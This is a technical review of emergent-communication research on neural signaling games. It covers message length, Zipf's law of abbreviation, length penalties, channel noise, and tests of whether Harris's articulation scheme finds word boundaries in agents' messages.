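Counting the marker as a possible next character can also make other boundaries easier to find. In the language of "pako", "pamu", "tiko" and "timu", the branching entropy after "pa" is 1 bit. If "pa" is also a message and occurs as often as each of the others, "k", "m" and the marker are equally likely to follow it, and the entropy rises to 1.58 bits.

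*On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (2023) argues that compositional communication requires an adaptive limit on length. Its training method encourages each unit in a message to carry information that the others do not, so the sender can learn to produce the end marker instead of repeating units. This is a good reason to let messages end early when the amount of content varies, but "requires" is too strong. "Pako", "pamu", "tiko" and "timu" form a perfectly compositional language in which every message has four characters.

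### Reasons to keep the length fixed

Messages of a fixed length can contain segments of different lengths. An eight-character message can consist of "pa" and "timuko" or of "patimu" and "ko". The number of segments determines only their mean length. Gilberti and colleagues build test languages from segments of mixed length.

Fixed-length languages are also easier to compare. Positional disentanglement, a measure from the same 2020 study as bag-of-symbols disentanglement, tests whether each position in the message gives information about one particular attribute. It needs every message to have the same positions. Cutting messages into segments leaves some with more units than others, so Gilberti and colleagues apply the measure only to individual characters.

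Variable length introduces a confound, because a longer message has more places for a boundary. The algorithm based on Harris's scheme can place a boundary at 30 positions in a 32-character message and at 10 in a 12-character message. If it wrongly marks one position in ten, the longer message gets three false boundaries and the shorter one gets one. The number of comparisons grows even faster, more than quadrupling from 16 characters to 32.

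Suppose agents describe objects with more attributes in longer messages, and the number of boundaries also rises. The extra boundaries could separate words for the extra attributes, or they could all be false alarms. Dividing the number of boundaries by the number of possible positions would help tell these cases apart, and a comparison with random messages of the same lengths would help more. This problem affects the later experiments of Ueda and Taniguchi.

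The claim that fixed-length messages are easier to train has less support. A fixed length does spare the sender from deciding when to stop, but Havrylov and Titov found that with their faster training method, agents needed *fewer* updates when the maximum length was larger. With REINFORCE, they found no clear relationship. However, these results are about maximum length, and they did not compare senders that could stop with senders that could not.

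When messages can vary in length, their average length at the start of training depends on the size of the alphabet. An untrained sender picks every character, including the end marker, about equally often. If there were no maximum length, its messages would average about nine characters with an alphabet of nine, and about 40 with an alphabet of 40. Ueda and Taniguchi found that larger alphabets still gave longer messages after training, and think this initial difference is probably why. Comparisons of word lengths across alphabets would have to account for it.

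The end marker's advantages also depend on the sender using it before the limit. In one test in *CtD*, senders could use up to eight characters but averaged 8.0 with one training method and 7.8 with another, so the length of their messages was nearly fixed.

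## Why messages of free length grew to the maximum, from 2019

Zipf's law of abbreviation holds that frequent words tend to be short. English speakers, for example, use "it", "go" and "nice" far more often than "entity", "locomote" and "agreeable". According to *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length*, tests on texts in 986 languages from 80 families found this pattern in every language. The usual explanation is least effort. Gilman, Durrant and colleagues (2025) write in *Does Zipf’s law of abbreviation shape birdsong?* that communication is more efficient when the words people use most are easier to produce.

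### The experiment of 2019

Agents with an end marker could abbreviate in the same way. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether they do. The sender saw one of 1,000 inputs, and the receiver had to identify it. The *r*-th most frequent input had a probability proportional to 1/*r*, so the first came up in 13% of rounds and the last a thousand times less often. Each input was only an identity number with no attributes, which makes a message more like a single word than a sentence.

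The alphabets had 3, 5, 10, 40 or 1,000 characters, counting the end marker, and the maximum length was 2, 6, 11 or 30. Both agents were LSTMs, networks that process a string one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed only the runs in which the agents got more than 99% of the inputs right, which were about half of the runs in the settings they report.

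They compared the agents' messages with three other codes. The first is the optimal code, which gives the shortest strings to the most frequent inputs. The second comes from random typing, in which a monkey picks each key with equal probability until it hits the end marker, and starts again if the string is already taken. Frequent inputs tend to get their strings first, while short strings are still available. With a small alphabet, random typing therefore obeys Zipf's law even though nothing in the process favors saving effort, which is an old objection to the least-effort explanation. The third is the 1,000 most frequent words in each of four human languages.

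The table gives average lengths for a limit of 30, weighted by how often each input occurs:

| Alphabet size | Optimal code | Random typing | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

By the same measure, English words average 3.68 letters and Arabic words 3.14.

The agents also gave the longest messages to the most frequent inputs. To test this, Chaabouni and colleagues shuffled the message lengths among the inputs 100,000 times and recalculated the average length, weighted by input frequency, each time. Almost every shuffle would raise this average in a language that obeys Zipf's law, but almost every shuffle lowered it for the agents with alphabets of 5, 10 and 40 characters. With 1,000 characters there was no significant relation, since nearly every message was at the length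 limit. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, had asked for such a test because the submitted version supported its main claim only with a plot.

The reversal is statistically clear but can be very small. In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) trained the same kind of agents with an alphabet of 40. The average message length was 29.6 with all inputs weighted equally and 29.9 with frequent inputs weighted more heavily. The larger effect is that all the messages are long, which also happened when Chaabouni and colleagues made all inputs equally frequent.

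### Where the length comes from

Chaabouni and colleagues examined 90 untrained senders and found that they produced every character equally often, so they had no initial bias toward long messages. With an alphabet of five and a limit of 30, such a sender averages five characters, so training must have added about 22. With an alphabet of 40, it already averages about 21 before training, so the small alphabets are better evidence that training lengthens messages.

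Chaabouni and colleagues attribute the growth to the receiver. They gave several sets of messages to 50 untrained receivers and measured how far apart the messages left the receivers' internal states. The trained agents' long messages separated the states most, which should make those messages the easiest to tell apart. Human words separated the states less. A sender therefore benefits from long messages, and the extra characters take it no effort. Chaabouni and colleagues cite a similar result from an artificial-language experiment by Kanwal and colleagues, in which human participants preferred longer forms when these took no extra effort.

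This explanation is plausible, but the test did not isolate the effect of length. The agents' messages were also much more repetitive than the others, and repetition could affect the receiver's state too. Varying the length of otherwise similar messages would be a better test. Another reviewer wondered whether the effect was specific to LSTMs, and the published paper leaves testing other architectures to later work.

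Ueda and Washio (2021), in *On the Relationship between Zipf’s Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise*, identified another cause, in the training procedure. Researchers usually give the sender a bonus for varied choices, so that it explores different messages. Suppose a sender has learned to end a message after five characters and gives the end marker a probability of 90% at that point. This choice has low entropy, so the bonus pushes the marker's probability down. The sender then continues past five characters more often, and the message grows.

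When Ueda and Washio halved the weight of the bonus with each additional character, messages became shorter. Chaabouni et al. and Rita et al. had both used the ordinary bonus, so the receiver's preference is probably not the only reason for their long messages. But even with the weaker bonus, frequent inputs got longer messages than rare ones. Ueda and Taniguchi later traced the problem to a prior over messages implicit in the usual training objective.

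### Making length costly

The simplest remedy is to charge the sender for every character. Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log *R*(*x* | *m*) + *α*|*m*|,

where |*m*| is the length of the message and *α* is the price of one character. With *α* = 0.5, an extra character is worthwhile only if it multiplies the receiver's probability for the correct input by more than *e*^0.5, or about 1.65. Once that probability is above 61%, no further character can pay for itself.

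For an alphabet of 40 symbols, this penalty cut the weighted average message length from 29.40 to 7.22, and the messages followed Zipf's law. They were still about twice as long as English words. Training was slower and failed more often, and a large enough penalty made it fail altogether.

The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) calls the initial absence of Zipf's law perhaps the most illustrative mismatch between human and machine languages. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026), which used a different task, agents communicated about numbers of dots. There too, skewed frequencies did not make the agents' codes more efficient without an explicit penalty for longer messages.

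Rita and colleagues changed both agents. Their "lazy" sender receives a penalty per character, *α* = accuracy⁴⁵/10, which rises with the agents' accuracy. The penalty is about 0.001 at 90% accuracy, 0.064 at 99% and 0.1 at 100%. The agents can therefore explore long messages first and shorten them once they communicate well. This delay matters because ordinary agents became successful only after their messages had grown beyond about 25 characters.

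Their "impatient" receiver makes a guess after every character, and its loss is the average over all guesses. A sender that begins with 20 characters of filler now does badly, because the receiver's first 20 guesses are poor.

| Code (alphabet of 40, limit of 30) | Mean length | Mean length weighted by frequency | Informative characters per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 29.6 | 29.91 | 3.33 |
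| Lazy sender, impatient receiver | 5.49 | 3.78 | 2.67 |
| Four human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 | – |
| Optimal code | 2.96 | 2.29 | 1.96 |

To count informative characters, Rita and colleagues replaced one character at a time with a random one and checked whether the receiver's answer changed. In ordinary agents' messages, only 11% of characters were informative, and they were at the very end. With the lazy sender and impatient receiver, 60% were informative, and they were at the beginning. Without the uninformative characters, the lengths of the ordinary agents' messages follow Zipf's law and are close to optimal.

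"Uninformative" may be too strong for some of these characters. If a message contains the same information twice and the receiver needs only one copy, changing a single character in either copy has no effect, so both copies count as uninformative.

Neither change alone was enough. With a lazy sender and an ordinary receiver, the information stayed at the end of the message, so shortening messages lowered accuracy. The lower accuracy switched the penalty off, and the messages stayed near the limit. With an ordinary sender and an impatient receiver, the information moved to the front and frequent inputs got shorter messages, but the average length settled at about 20.

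The receiver's loss is averaged over the characters of a message, which helps explain this second result. Suppose the loss is 4 after the first character, 2 after the second, and zero from the third on. A message of three characters then has an average loss of 2, while one of 30 characters has an average loss of 0.2. Under impatience, filler before the information raises the average loss but filler after it lowers the average, so some other pressure is needed to make the sender stop.

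Rita and colleagues conclude that near-optimal messages obeying Zipf's law emerge only if both agents change. As a general claim about Zipf's law, this conflicts with the 2019 result, where a constant penalty on the sender was enough. The conclusion does hold for their accuracy-dependent penalty, with which agents trained more reliably and produced much shorter messages.

### Noise in the agents' memory

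Human speakers face no explicit penalty for each sound, but Ueda and Washio suggested that limited memory might have the same effect as one, since people hold words in mind briefly before saying them and longer plans are easier to disrupt. They modelled this by adding random noise to the sender's memory at every step of training. In separate experiments, they added noise to the receiver's memory or randomly replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the characters in transit. The experiments used 256 inputs and an alphabet of 40 characters.

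Ueda and Washio measured the correlation between how frequent an input was and how long its message was. A positive correlation means that more frequent inputs tended to get longer messages, the reverse of Zipf's law. The correlation was 0.33 without noise and fell to 0.11, 0.11 and 0.01 as noise in the sender's memory increased. It stayed at about 0.27 with noise in the receiver's memory, and between 0.24 and 0.26 when characters were replaced. They suggest that the receiver's noise matters little because it mainly makes the receiver forget the beginning of a message, which carries little information.

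Ueda and Washio conclude that noise in the sender is a factor in Zipf's law, "or at least" brings languages closer to it. Only the weaker claim has support, because the strongest noise removed the reverse pattern without producing the human one. That result comes from six successful runs out of 32, and noise may have affected which runs succeeded as well as what the agents learned. All these agents were also penalized for messages longer than 30 characters and could not exceed 40. Ueda and Washio acknowledge that this resembles the artificial pressure they wanted to avoid.

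### How filler becomes a segment

If a sender can stop early but almost never does, its language is effectively fixed-length, and segmenting it raises the same problems. The algorithm based on Harris's scheme makes 406 comparisons in a 30-character message. In the ordinary agents' messages, nearly all of these would involve characters that make no difference to the receiver.

Filler can mislead a segmentation algorithm even when it is repetitive. In one language from the 2019 experiments, messages consisted largely of a long run of one character followed by a long run of another. Suppose every message begins with "c", then has three or four copies of "a", then "b", and the number of copies makes no difference to the receiver. After "c", "ca" and "caa", the next character is certain. After "caaa", it is equally likely to be "a" or "b", so branching entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit and the algorithm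 marks a boundary. As a result, "caaa" looks like the most common word in the language, although it means nothing. Long runs of "a" also mislead byte-pair encoding, because they make "aa" a very frequent pair and one of the first to be merged.

The 2019 languages would make a good control for segmentation methods because their inputs had no attributes for a segment to name. If a method found as many segments in these languages as in one that describes attribute-value objects, its segments would be poor evidence of words.

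Length penalties reduce filler but do not eliminate it, especially with the small alphabets that are most useful in the search for words. When Rita and colleagues used an alphabet of ten, their lazy and impatient agents averaged 10.82 characters per message, against 4.08 for the optimal code, and only 40% of the characters were informative. Researchers could expose much of the filler by replacing a whole segment and checking whether the receiver's answer changes, but this test would also reject a real word if the sender had repeated it elsewhere in the message.

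### Do agents add redundancy when the channel is noisy?

Extra characters can be useful if some get lost. Ueda and Washio found that replacing characters in transit made each remaining character matter less to the receiver, which suggests the messages were more redundant. Two studies from 2025 disagree about whether agents respond to noise this way.

Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, report that they do. Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025), in *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, expected the same but found no such increase in the messages the sender produced. Their experiments differed in almost every respect:

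| | Vital and colleagues | Klamra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | always 10 | at most 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| Alphabet size | 20 | 10 |
| Receiver's choice in tests | among 1,024 or 4,096 photographs | among 5 objects |
| Noise | hides characters | hides or deletes characters |
| Share of characters affected in training | 25%, 50% or 75% | up to 30% |
| Measure of redundancy | accuracy with characters hidden | entropy of the messages |

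Vital and colleagues tested their agents by hiding more and more of each message. With 4,096 photographs to choose from, agents trained without noise fell from 97% accuracy to about 75% when one character was missing. Agents trained with half the characters hidden also started at 97% but didn't fall to about 75% until five were missing. Vital and colleagues infer that these agents had learned to send the same information more than once.

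The comparison probably overstates the difference between the two languages. A special "unknown" character replaced each hidden one, and receivers trained without noise had never seen it, so some of their errors may come from the unfamiliar character rather than the missing information. Training new receivers on damaged messages from both kinds of sender would separate the two effects.

Klamra and colleagues measured redundancy directly as

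*R* = 1 − H(*M*)/H_max(*M*),

where H(*M*) is the entropy of the messages and H_max(*M*) is the most it could be for messages of that length. If the messages are "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", all equally likely, both values are 2 bits and the redundancy is zero. If the sender says everything twice ("aaaa", "abab", "baba", "bbbb"), the entropy is still 2 bits but the maximum is 4, and the redundancy is 50%.

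In most settings, the redundancy of the messages sent fell or stayed the same as noise increased. The sender was penalized slightly for length, but removing the penalty gave similar values. In some settings, topographic similarity increased instead. Klamra and colleagues suggest that compositional messages also protect against noise, because if "red hat" loses a word, the other word may still identify the object, especially when there are only five candidates. Their noise-trained agents also coped better with most kinds of damage, so robustness alone is weak evidence of redundancy.

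Their measure, too, can miss redundancy. It counts redundancy per character, so a sender can protect its messages by making them longer without raising the score. This seems to have happened in one setting, where the channel deleted characters, the inputs were lists of features, and noise pushed the average length almost to the maximum. The measure also treats random variation as information. If a sender alternates randomly between two synonyms, its entropy is higher and its measured redundancy is therefore lower, although the receiver learns nothing more about the object.

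The two results are therefore compatible. The sender in the first study could not shorten its messages, and it had plenty of room for repetition, because ten characters from an alphabet of 20 can carry 43 bits and choosing among 4,096 photographs takes only 12. In the second study, messages could carry at most about 17 bits under the longest length limit and fewer than 7 under the shortest. Neither experiment tested whether agents that are free to write long messages would fill them with useful repetition.

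More recently, researchers have tried to match message length to what the task requires. Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, still call managing message length under-explored. In their example, "dog" is enough to pick out a picture of a dog among cars but not among other breeds of dog. Their sender tests each message on a built-in receiver before sending it, and adjusts how it generates messages if the test suggests confusion. This improved accuracy on choices harder than those in training, and the sender used longer messages when needed.

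## The first tests for word boundaries, 2022 and 2023

Ryo Ueda, Taiga Ishii and Yusuke Miyao of the University of Tokyo were the first to apply Harris's articulation scheme to messages from neural agents. They presented early results in Japanese in March 2022 and a fuller study in English in 2023. They noted in the Japanese paper that nobody had yet tested whether character statistics alone reveal meaningful boundaries in emergent languages.

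They divided the problem into three questions:

1. Does conditional entropy fall steadily as the context gets longer?
2. Does branching entropy nevertheless rise in some places?
3. Do those rises mark boundaries between meaningful units?

The scheme holds only if the answer to question 3 is yes. But that question makes sense only if uncertainty generally falls and sometimes rises, as it does in human languages, and it was not obvious that this happens in emergent languages. In a talk on the 2023 study, Ueda answered the three questions "YES", "YES" and "Probably NO".

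### Twenty-four pairs of agents

The 2022 experiment used the reconstruction game, with messages of exactly 32 characters and an alphabet of eight. 上田 and colleagues built 4,096 objects in six ways: one attribute with 4,096 values, 2 attributes with 64 values each, 3 with 16, 4 with 8, 6 with 4, and 12 with 2. (The paper prints 6 instead of 16 for the three-attribute objects, but this must be a misprint, since 6³ is only 216.)

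They kept the number of objects the same so that the games would be about equally complex. This also gives every language the same amount of text, 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 characters, which makes the entropies easier to compare.

Both agents used a GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM. The researchers trained four pairs of agents for each kind of object, from different random starting points. They kept a language only if the receiver rebuilt at least 99% of the 4,096 objects correctly. One pair with 12-attribute objects fell short, which left 23 languages.

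Ueda and colleagues then ran the boundary-finding algorithm with nine thresholds, from 0 to 2 bits in steps of 0.25, since they had no known boundaries to tune the threshold against. They called the results "hypothetical boundaries" because an emergent language might not have real ones.

*On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme* (Ueda, Ishii and Miyao, 2023) was the fuller study and added two more ways to check whether the segments were meaningful. Its messages evidently still had a fixed length, because its alphabet had no end marker. When Ueda and Taniguchi later let messages end early, they made the alphabet one character larger to include an end marker and kept the same maximum message length of 32 characters.

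### Falling and rising entropy

In all 23 languages of the 2022 experiment, conditional entropy fell steadily as the context grew. It did not always do so in messages from untrained senders, so Ueda and colleagues conclude that the steady fall develops during training.

The fall is weak evidence of word-like segments, because the design makes a fall hard to avoid. A successful sender's messages carry about 12 bits over 32 characters, an average of 0.375 bits per character for a reader who has seen the whole message so far. A reader who has seen only one character may face up to 3 bits of uncertainty about the next. Unless the characters are very predictable even with little context, uncertainty must fall as the context grows. The estimate also falls for an equal number of random messages of the same length, because each long context occurs so few times.

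The contrast with untrained senders may have a simple cause, although it seems to count against this explanation. Suppose a language has two messages, "xyza" and "xyzb". With contexts of one character, the next character is certain after "x" and "y" and uncertain only after "z", so conditional entropy is 0.33 bits. It is 0.5 bits with contexts of two characters and 1 bit with three. It rises because longer contexts fit only near the end of a message and so leave out the predictable beginning. An untrained sender may well start its messages the same way for many objects, and training would change that simply by making the messages different. 上田 and colleagues did not investigate the cause, so this is only one possibility.

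Branching entropy rose in places, and the algorithm found boundaries for every kind of object at every threshold below 2 bits. These rises alone prove little, because by a rough calculation a random set of the same size would contain about twenty rises of more than 1.75 bits.

The number of rises is more informative. Ueda and colleagues show one message about a two-attribute object that has four boundaries at a threshold of 1.25 bits. Random messages would have roughly one boundary for every ten messages at that threshold, so if the example is typical, chance alone does not explain the rises.

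Sharp rises don't necessarily mark words, since runs of filler can produce them too. The 2022 experiment compared trained senders with untrained ones, but not with random strings or with a constructed language known to contain words.

### Three substitutes for an answer key

Nobody speaks an emergent language, so there are no hand-marked word boundaries to compare with those the algorithm finds. Ueda points out that the language may not even have words.

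The researchers do know what the messages are about. If segments name attribute values, then changing the number of attributes or values should change the segments in predictable ways. 上田 and colleagues derived one such prediction in 2022, and the 2023 study used three:

- **Boundaries:** objects with more attributes should have more boundaries in their messages. If a language has one segment for colour and one for shape, adding size should add another segment.
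- **Vocabulary:** when attributes have more values, the language should have more distinct segments, because each new colour needs its own word.
- **Similarity:** topographic similarity should be higher when the distance between messages is counted in segments than when it is counted in characters. This follows from double articulation, in which single characters carry no meaning.

The languages met none of these criteria. In 2022, the number of boundaries did not steadily increase or decrease with the number of attributes at any of the nine thresholds. For the 2023 study, Ueda summarizes all three results as "NO for all".

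Ueda and colleagues report that messages about objects with one attribute seemed to have the most boundaries. If the code used one segment per attribute value, these messages would have no internal boundaries, because each object has only one value to name.

This setting happens to serve as a control, and the algorithm did badly on it. The boundaries could still reflect some structure of the sender's own. For example, the sender might sort the 4,096 objects into arbitrary groups and begin every message about an object in a given group with the same string. These strings would help the receiver without corresponding to any attribute. Ueda and colleagues find it interesting that boundaries appeared regardless of the meanings people had given to the inputs, and leave open what the boundaries represent.

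The boundary test was also strict. If the six averages had fallen in a random order, they would have had a 1 in 720 chance of increasing perfectly. A success would therefore have been impressive, but a failure is less informative, because one swap between neighbouring averages is enough to cause it. With at most four languages for each kind of object, chance variation could easily produce such a swap. The high count for one-attribute objects makes a near miss across all six settings unlikely, but it is little evidence about the other five.

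### Perfect codes that fail the counting tests

One way to judge the criteria is to apply them to ideal codes. Suppose every message has exactly one segment for each attribute and no filler. The sender could use separate words for each attribute, as English does with colours and shapes. Or it could use the same segments for every attribute and rely on their order, as in the date 03/04, where "03" can be a day or a month depending on its position.

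| Attributes × values | Boundaries per message | Distinct segments if each attribute has its own | Distinct segments if attributes share them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 64 | 1 | 128 | 64 |
| 3 × 16 | 2 | 48 | 16 |
| 4 × 8 | 3 | 32 | 8 |
| 6 × 4 | 5 | 24 | 4 |
| 12 × 2 | 11 | 24 | 2 |

With separate words, the number of distinct segments is the number of attributes times the number of values. It is 24 both for six attributes with four values each and for twelve attributes with two. A perfect language would fail the vocabulary criterion if it required a strict increase, because doubling the number of values from two to four would add no segments. The code with shared segments would pass, even though none of its segments has a fixed meaning. A fairer test would accept the tie, and a stricter one would compare the numbers of segments with 128, 48, 32, 24 and 24 instead of checking only their order.

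Both counting criteria also depend on the sender expressing the researcher's attributes one at a time, which the reward does not require. With 4 attributes of 8 values, the sender could express two attributes in one unit that cannot be split, which linguists call fusion. Each pair of attributes has 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, so the language would have two segments per message and 128 distinct segments, the same as the ideal code for 2 attributes of 64 values. The sender could get the same counts by fusing 6 attributes of 4 values in threes (4³ = 64) or 12 attributes of 2 values in sixes (2⁶ = 64). The number of boundaries and the vocabulary size would then be the same in all four settings, and the languages would fail both counting tests even though every segment had a clear meaning.

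### Boundaries that leave no statistical trace

A language can also have one segment per attribute value without any statistical sign of it. With an alphabet of eight, the shortest possible code for 2 attributes with 64 values each uses two characters per value, and all 8² = 64 two-character strings are in use. The shortest code uses one character per value for 4 attributes with 8 values each, and four characters per value for one attribute with 4,096 values.

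All three languages consist of exactly the same messages, namely every possible string of four characters. But their true boundaries differ:

| Objects | Unit of meaning | True boundaries in "abcd" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attribute, 4,096 values | four characters | abcd |
| 2 attributes, 64 values | two characters | ab\|cd |
| 4 attributes, 8 values | one character | a\|b\|c\|d |

The three languages have identical sets of messages, so no method that uses only the messages can tell them apart. Branching entropy is 3 bits after every string, so it never rises, and Harris's scheme gives no boundaries in any of them. Adding the same 28 characters of filler to every message would not help, because the sets would still be identical.

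The scheme works on human languages because they use only a small fraction of their possible strings. English has the word "natural" but not "naturbl" or "naturcl", so the end of the word is predictable, while the start of the next one is not. An emergent language with 32 characters per message could also leave most strings unused, so the method could work there, but neither success in the game nor compositionality guarantees that its words will have this property.

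The choice of threshold can also determine how many boundaries the algorithm finds. Suppose the objects have 12 attributes with two values each. The sender writes "a" or "b" for each attribute and then fills the other 20 positions with "c". There are 12 true boundaries, one after each attribute. A longer string of a's and b's is more likely to be near the end of the description, so the filler is more likely to come next, and branching entropy rises by at most 0.04 bits with each character. The algorithm finds 11 of the 12 boundaries with a threshold of 0 and none with a threshold of 0.25. Trying several thresholds, as Ueda and colleagues did, guards against relying on one bad choice, but it can't show which threshold is right for a particular language. The best threshold may also differ between kinds of objects, which would distort comparisons among them.

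### When a success would count only once

The criteria can be too easy to meet as well as too strict. The design keeps the number of objects at 4,096, so reducing the number of attributes means increasing the number of values each can take. The boundary and vocabulary criteria therefore both test the effect of the same change. As the number of attributes falls from 12 to 2, there should be fewer boundaries and more distinct segments.

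Cutting any text in fewer places tends to produce more distinct pieces, even if the text has no words. Suppose a program cuts 4,096 random messages of 32 letters into pieces of equal length:

| Cuts per message | Length of pieces | Number of pieces | Distinct pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 letters | 32,768 | about 4,095 |
| 3 | 8 letters | 16,384 | about 16,376 |

Only 4,096 four-letter strings are possible, compared with nearly 17 million eight-letter strings, so most of the short pieces are repeats and almost every long piece is new. Making fewer cuts therefore gives four times as many distinct segments, although none of them means anything.

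If the number of boundaries increased with the number of attributes for some unrelated reason, the language would tend to meet the vocabulary criterion too. Meeting both criteria is therefore much weaker evidence than passing two independent tests. This did not affect the 2022 and 2023 conclusions, because the languages failed both, but it matters for any later language that passes them.

Varying the number of values while keeping the number of attributes fixed would separate the two predictions. With three attributes, for example, one could compare 4, 8 and 16 values per attribute. But the number of objects would then grow from 64 to 4,096, which would also increase the amount of text from which the algorithm computes entropies. The equal-sized sets avoid that problem, but in them the number of values falls as the number of attributes rises.

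### Characters against segments

Comparing topographic similarity over characters and over segments is better than counting boundaries, because the result depends on where the boundaries are. The count would be the same if every boundary were one character too early. The table shows both versions of the measure for small languages about a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, in that order.

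| Segmented messages | Similarity over characters | Similarity over segments | Criterion met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab\|bc, ab\|cb, ca\|bc, ca\|cb | 0.63 | 1 | yes |
| pa\|ko, pa\|mu, ti\|ko, ti\|mu | 1 | 1 | no |
| p\|ako, p\|amu, t\|iko, t\|imu | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| pa\|ko, po\|mu, ti\|ko, ti\|mu | 0.89 | 0.71 | no |

The words in the top row share letters, so character edits are a poor guide to meaning. The messages "abcb" (red circle) and "cabc" (blue square) differ in both colour and shape, but adding a "c" at the front of the first and removing its last "b" produces the second. Those two edits are no more than it takes to convert between two messages that differ only in colour. Counting whole segments instead removes the accidental resemblance, and the language passes the test.

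The language of "pako" and "pamu" is just as compositional, and its boundaries are correct. But no letter occurs in two of its words, so replacing a word always takes two character edits. The number of character edits therefore tracks differences in meaning perfectly, and counting segments instead cannot raise the score. The language fails because the criterion requires a strictly higher score. Any language where each character is a complete word also fails, because its characters and segments are identical.

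If the algorithm cuts these same messages one character too early, the score over segments falls to 0.5, and the criterion correctly rejects the segmentation. The score falls because "ako" and "iko" now count as completely different units, although both contain the word for "square".

In the bottom row the boundaries are right, but red has two spellings, "pa" before a square and "po" before a circle. These are partly alike when compared by character but as different as any two words when compared by segment, so the segment score drops below the character score. Ueda and Taniguchi suspect that such "spelling variation" may be one reason languages in their later experiment also failed this criterion. Human languages have it too, as in English "a" and "an", but a dictionary can list both forms under one meaning.

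Here, one-attribute objects cannot serve as an accidental control to check whether the comparison gives misleading results when there is nothing to combine. Any two different one-attribute objects differ in exactly one attribute, so all distances between meanings are equal and, as Ueda and Taniguchi note, topographic similarity is undefined.

### No words, or words that the method misses

In the abstract of the 2023 paper, Ueda and colleagues conclude, fairly carefully, that emergent languages in signaling games lack meaningful word boundaries "in terms of" Harris's scheme. Ueda goes further in the summary of the talk, saying that the scheme does not hold for emergent languages and that this implies they "lack meaningful words".

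That last step needs an extra assumption, which Ueda partly spells out at the end of the talk. For the segments to be meaningful in the intended sense, they must correspond one to one with attributes, and the characters inside each segment must depend on each other enough for entropy to reveal where it ends. A failed test shows that at least one of these conditions does not hold or that the algorithm applied the scheme badly, but it does not show which of these caused the failure.

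One explanation is that the agents' languages have no words. The sender may give each object an arbitrary string, or spread the information about every attribute over the whole message. The other explanation is that the languages have units of meaning that this method misses. These could be single characters, units that combine several attributes, words with several spellings, or tightly packed strings that leave no statistical trace. Filler could also hide a few real boundaries among many false ones.

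The one-attribute result fits both explanations. It is good evidence that the boundaries this algorithm finds need not separate attribute values. For the same reason, the algorithm is poorly suited to proving that there are no boundaries between attribute values. The results are therefore a better reason to distrust the segments than to conclude that there are no words.

Ueda and colleagues conclude that the standard signaling game lacks something that human communication has. In 2022, the group suggested methods that make languages more compositional, citing work in which successive generations of neural agents learn from one another. Ueda and Taniguchi later instead let messages vary in length and changed what the agents were trained to optimise.

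## Variable length with a learned model of messages, 2023 and 2024

After 2019, few researchers let agents choose the length of their messages. 上田 (2023), in *創発言語はなぜ Zipf短縮に従わないのか？*, suspects this is because the messages become unnaturally long, a length penalty can make training unstable, and it is unclear what such a penalty stands for in human language. Ueda and Taniguchi returned to variable length and replaced the hand-set penalty with a model of the messages that the receiver learned during the game.

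### The game as a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks that learns to compress data. An encoder turns each input into a hidden variable, usually a list of real numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the input from it. The model also has a prior, a probability distribution over hidden values that does not depend on the input. Training improves the reconstruction while keeping the encoder's output close to the prior.

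Ueda and Taniguchi point out that the reconstruction game has almost the same parts. The sender is the encoder, the receiver is the decoder, and the message is the hidden variable. Only the prior seems to be missing. They supplied one by giving the receiver a second task, which is to predict each character of the message from the characters before it, without knowing the object. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole message:

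*P*(*m*) = *P*(*m*₁) × *P*(*m*₂ | *m*₁) × … × *P*(*m*ₖ | *m*₁…*m*ₖ₋₁).

The receiver thus learns a small language model of the sender's messages. For each object *x*, training maximises

E[log *R*(*x* | *m*)] − *β* KL(*S*(*M* | *x*) ‖ *P*(*M*)),

where E is the average over the messages the sender might produce, *S*(*m* | *x*) is the probability that it produces message *m* for object *x*, and *β* is a weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log *S*(*m* | *x*) − log *P*(*m*) over the same messages. It is zero when the sender's messages for *x* follow the prior exactly, and it grows as they depart from it. Writing it out splits the objective into three parts:

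E[log *R*(*x* | *m*)] + *β* E[log *P*(*m*)] + *β* H(*S*(*M* | *x*)).

The first part is reconstruction, the usual reward for a correct guess. The second is log *P*(*m*), the negative of the message's surprisal, so more predictable messages score better. According to surprisal theory in psycholinguistics, less predictable words take more effort to process, so Ueda and Taniguchi interpret surprisal as the receiver's effort. The third part is the entropy of the sender's messages for a given object, which rewards the sender for trying different messages.

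In the language of "pako", "pamu", "tiko" and "timu", a receiver that has learned the messages well assigns equal probability to "p" and "t" at the start, so "p" has a surprisal of 1 bit. The "a" is then certain and adds no surprisal. The "k" adds another bit, and the "o" and the end marker add none, so "pako" has a total surprisal of 2 bits.

If *β* is large from the start, the sender can do well by ignoring the object and always sending the same message, which the receiver soon predicts perfectly. Ueda and Taniguchi therefore started with *β* far below 1 and raised it towards 1 on a schedule designed to keep the reconstruction error below 0.3. An error of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of about 74% for the correct object.

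Some earlier work had also used explicit priors. Havrylov and Titov used a model of human language, and Gupta, Resnick and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Capacity in Emergent Languages*, used a prior over strings of zeros and ones. Ueda (2024), in *Reinterpreting Signaling and Referential Games as Generative Models*, later extended the autoencoder interpretation to referential games.

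### The prior in the ordinary objective

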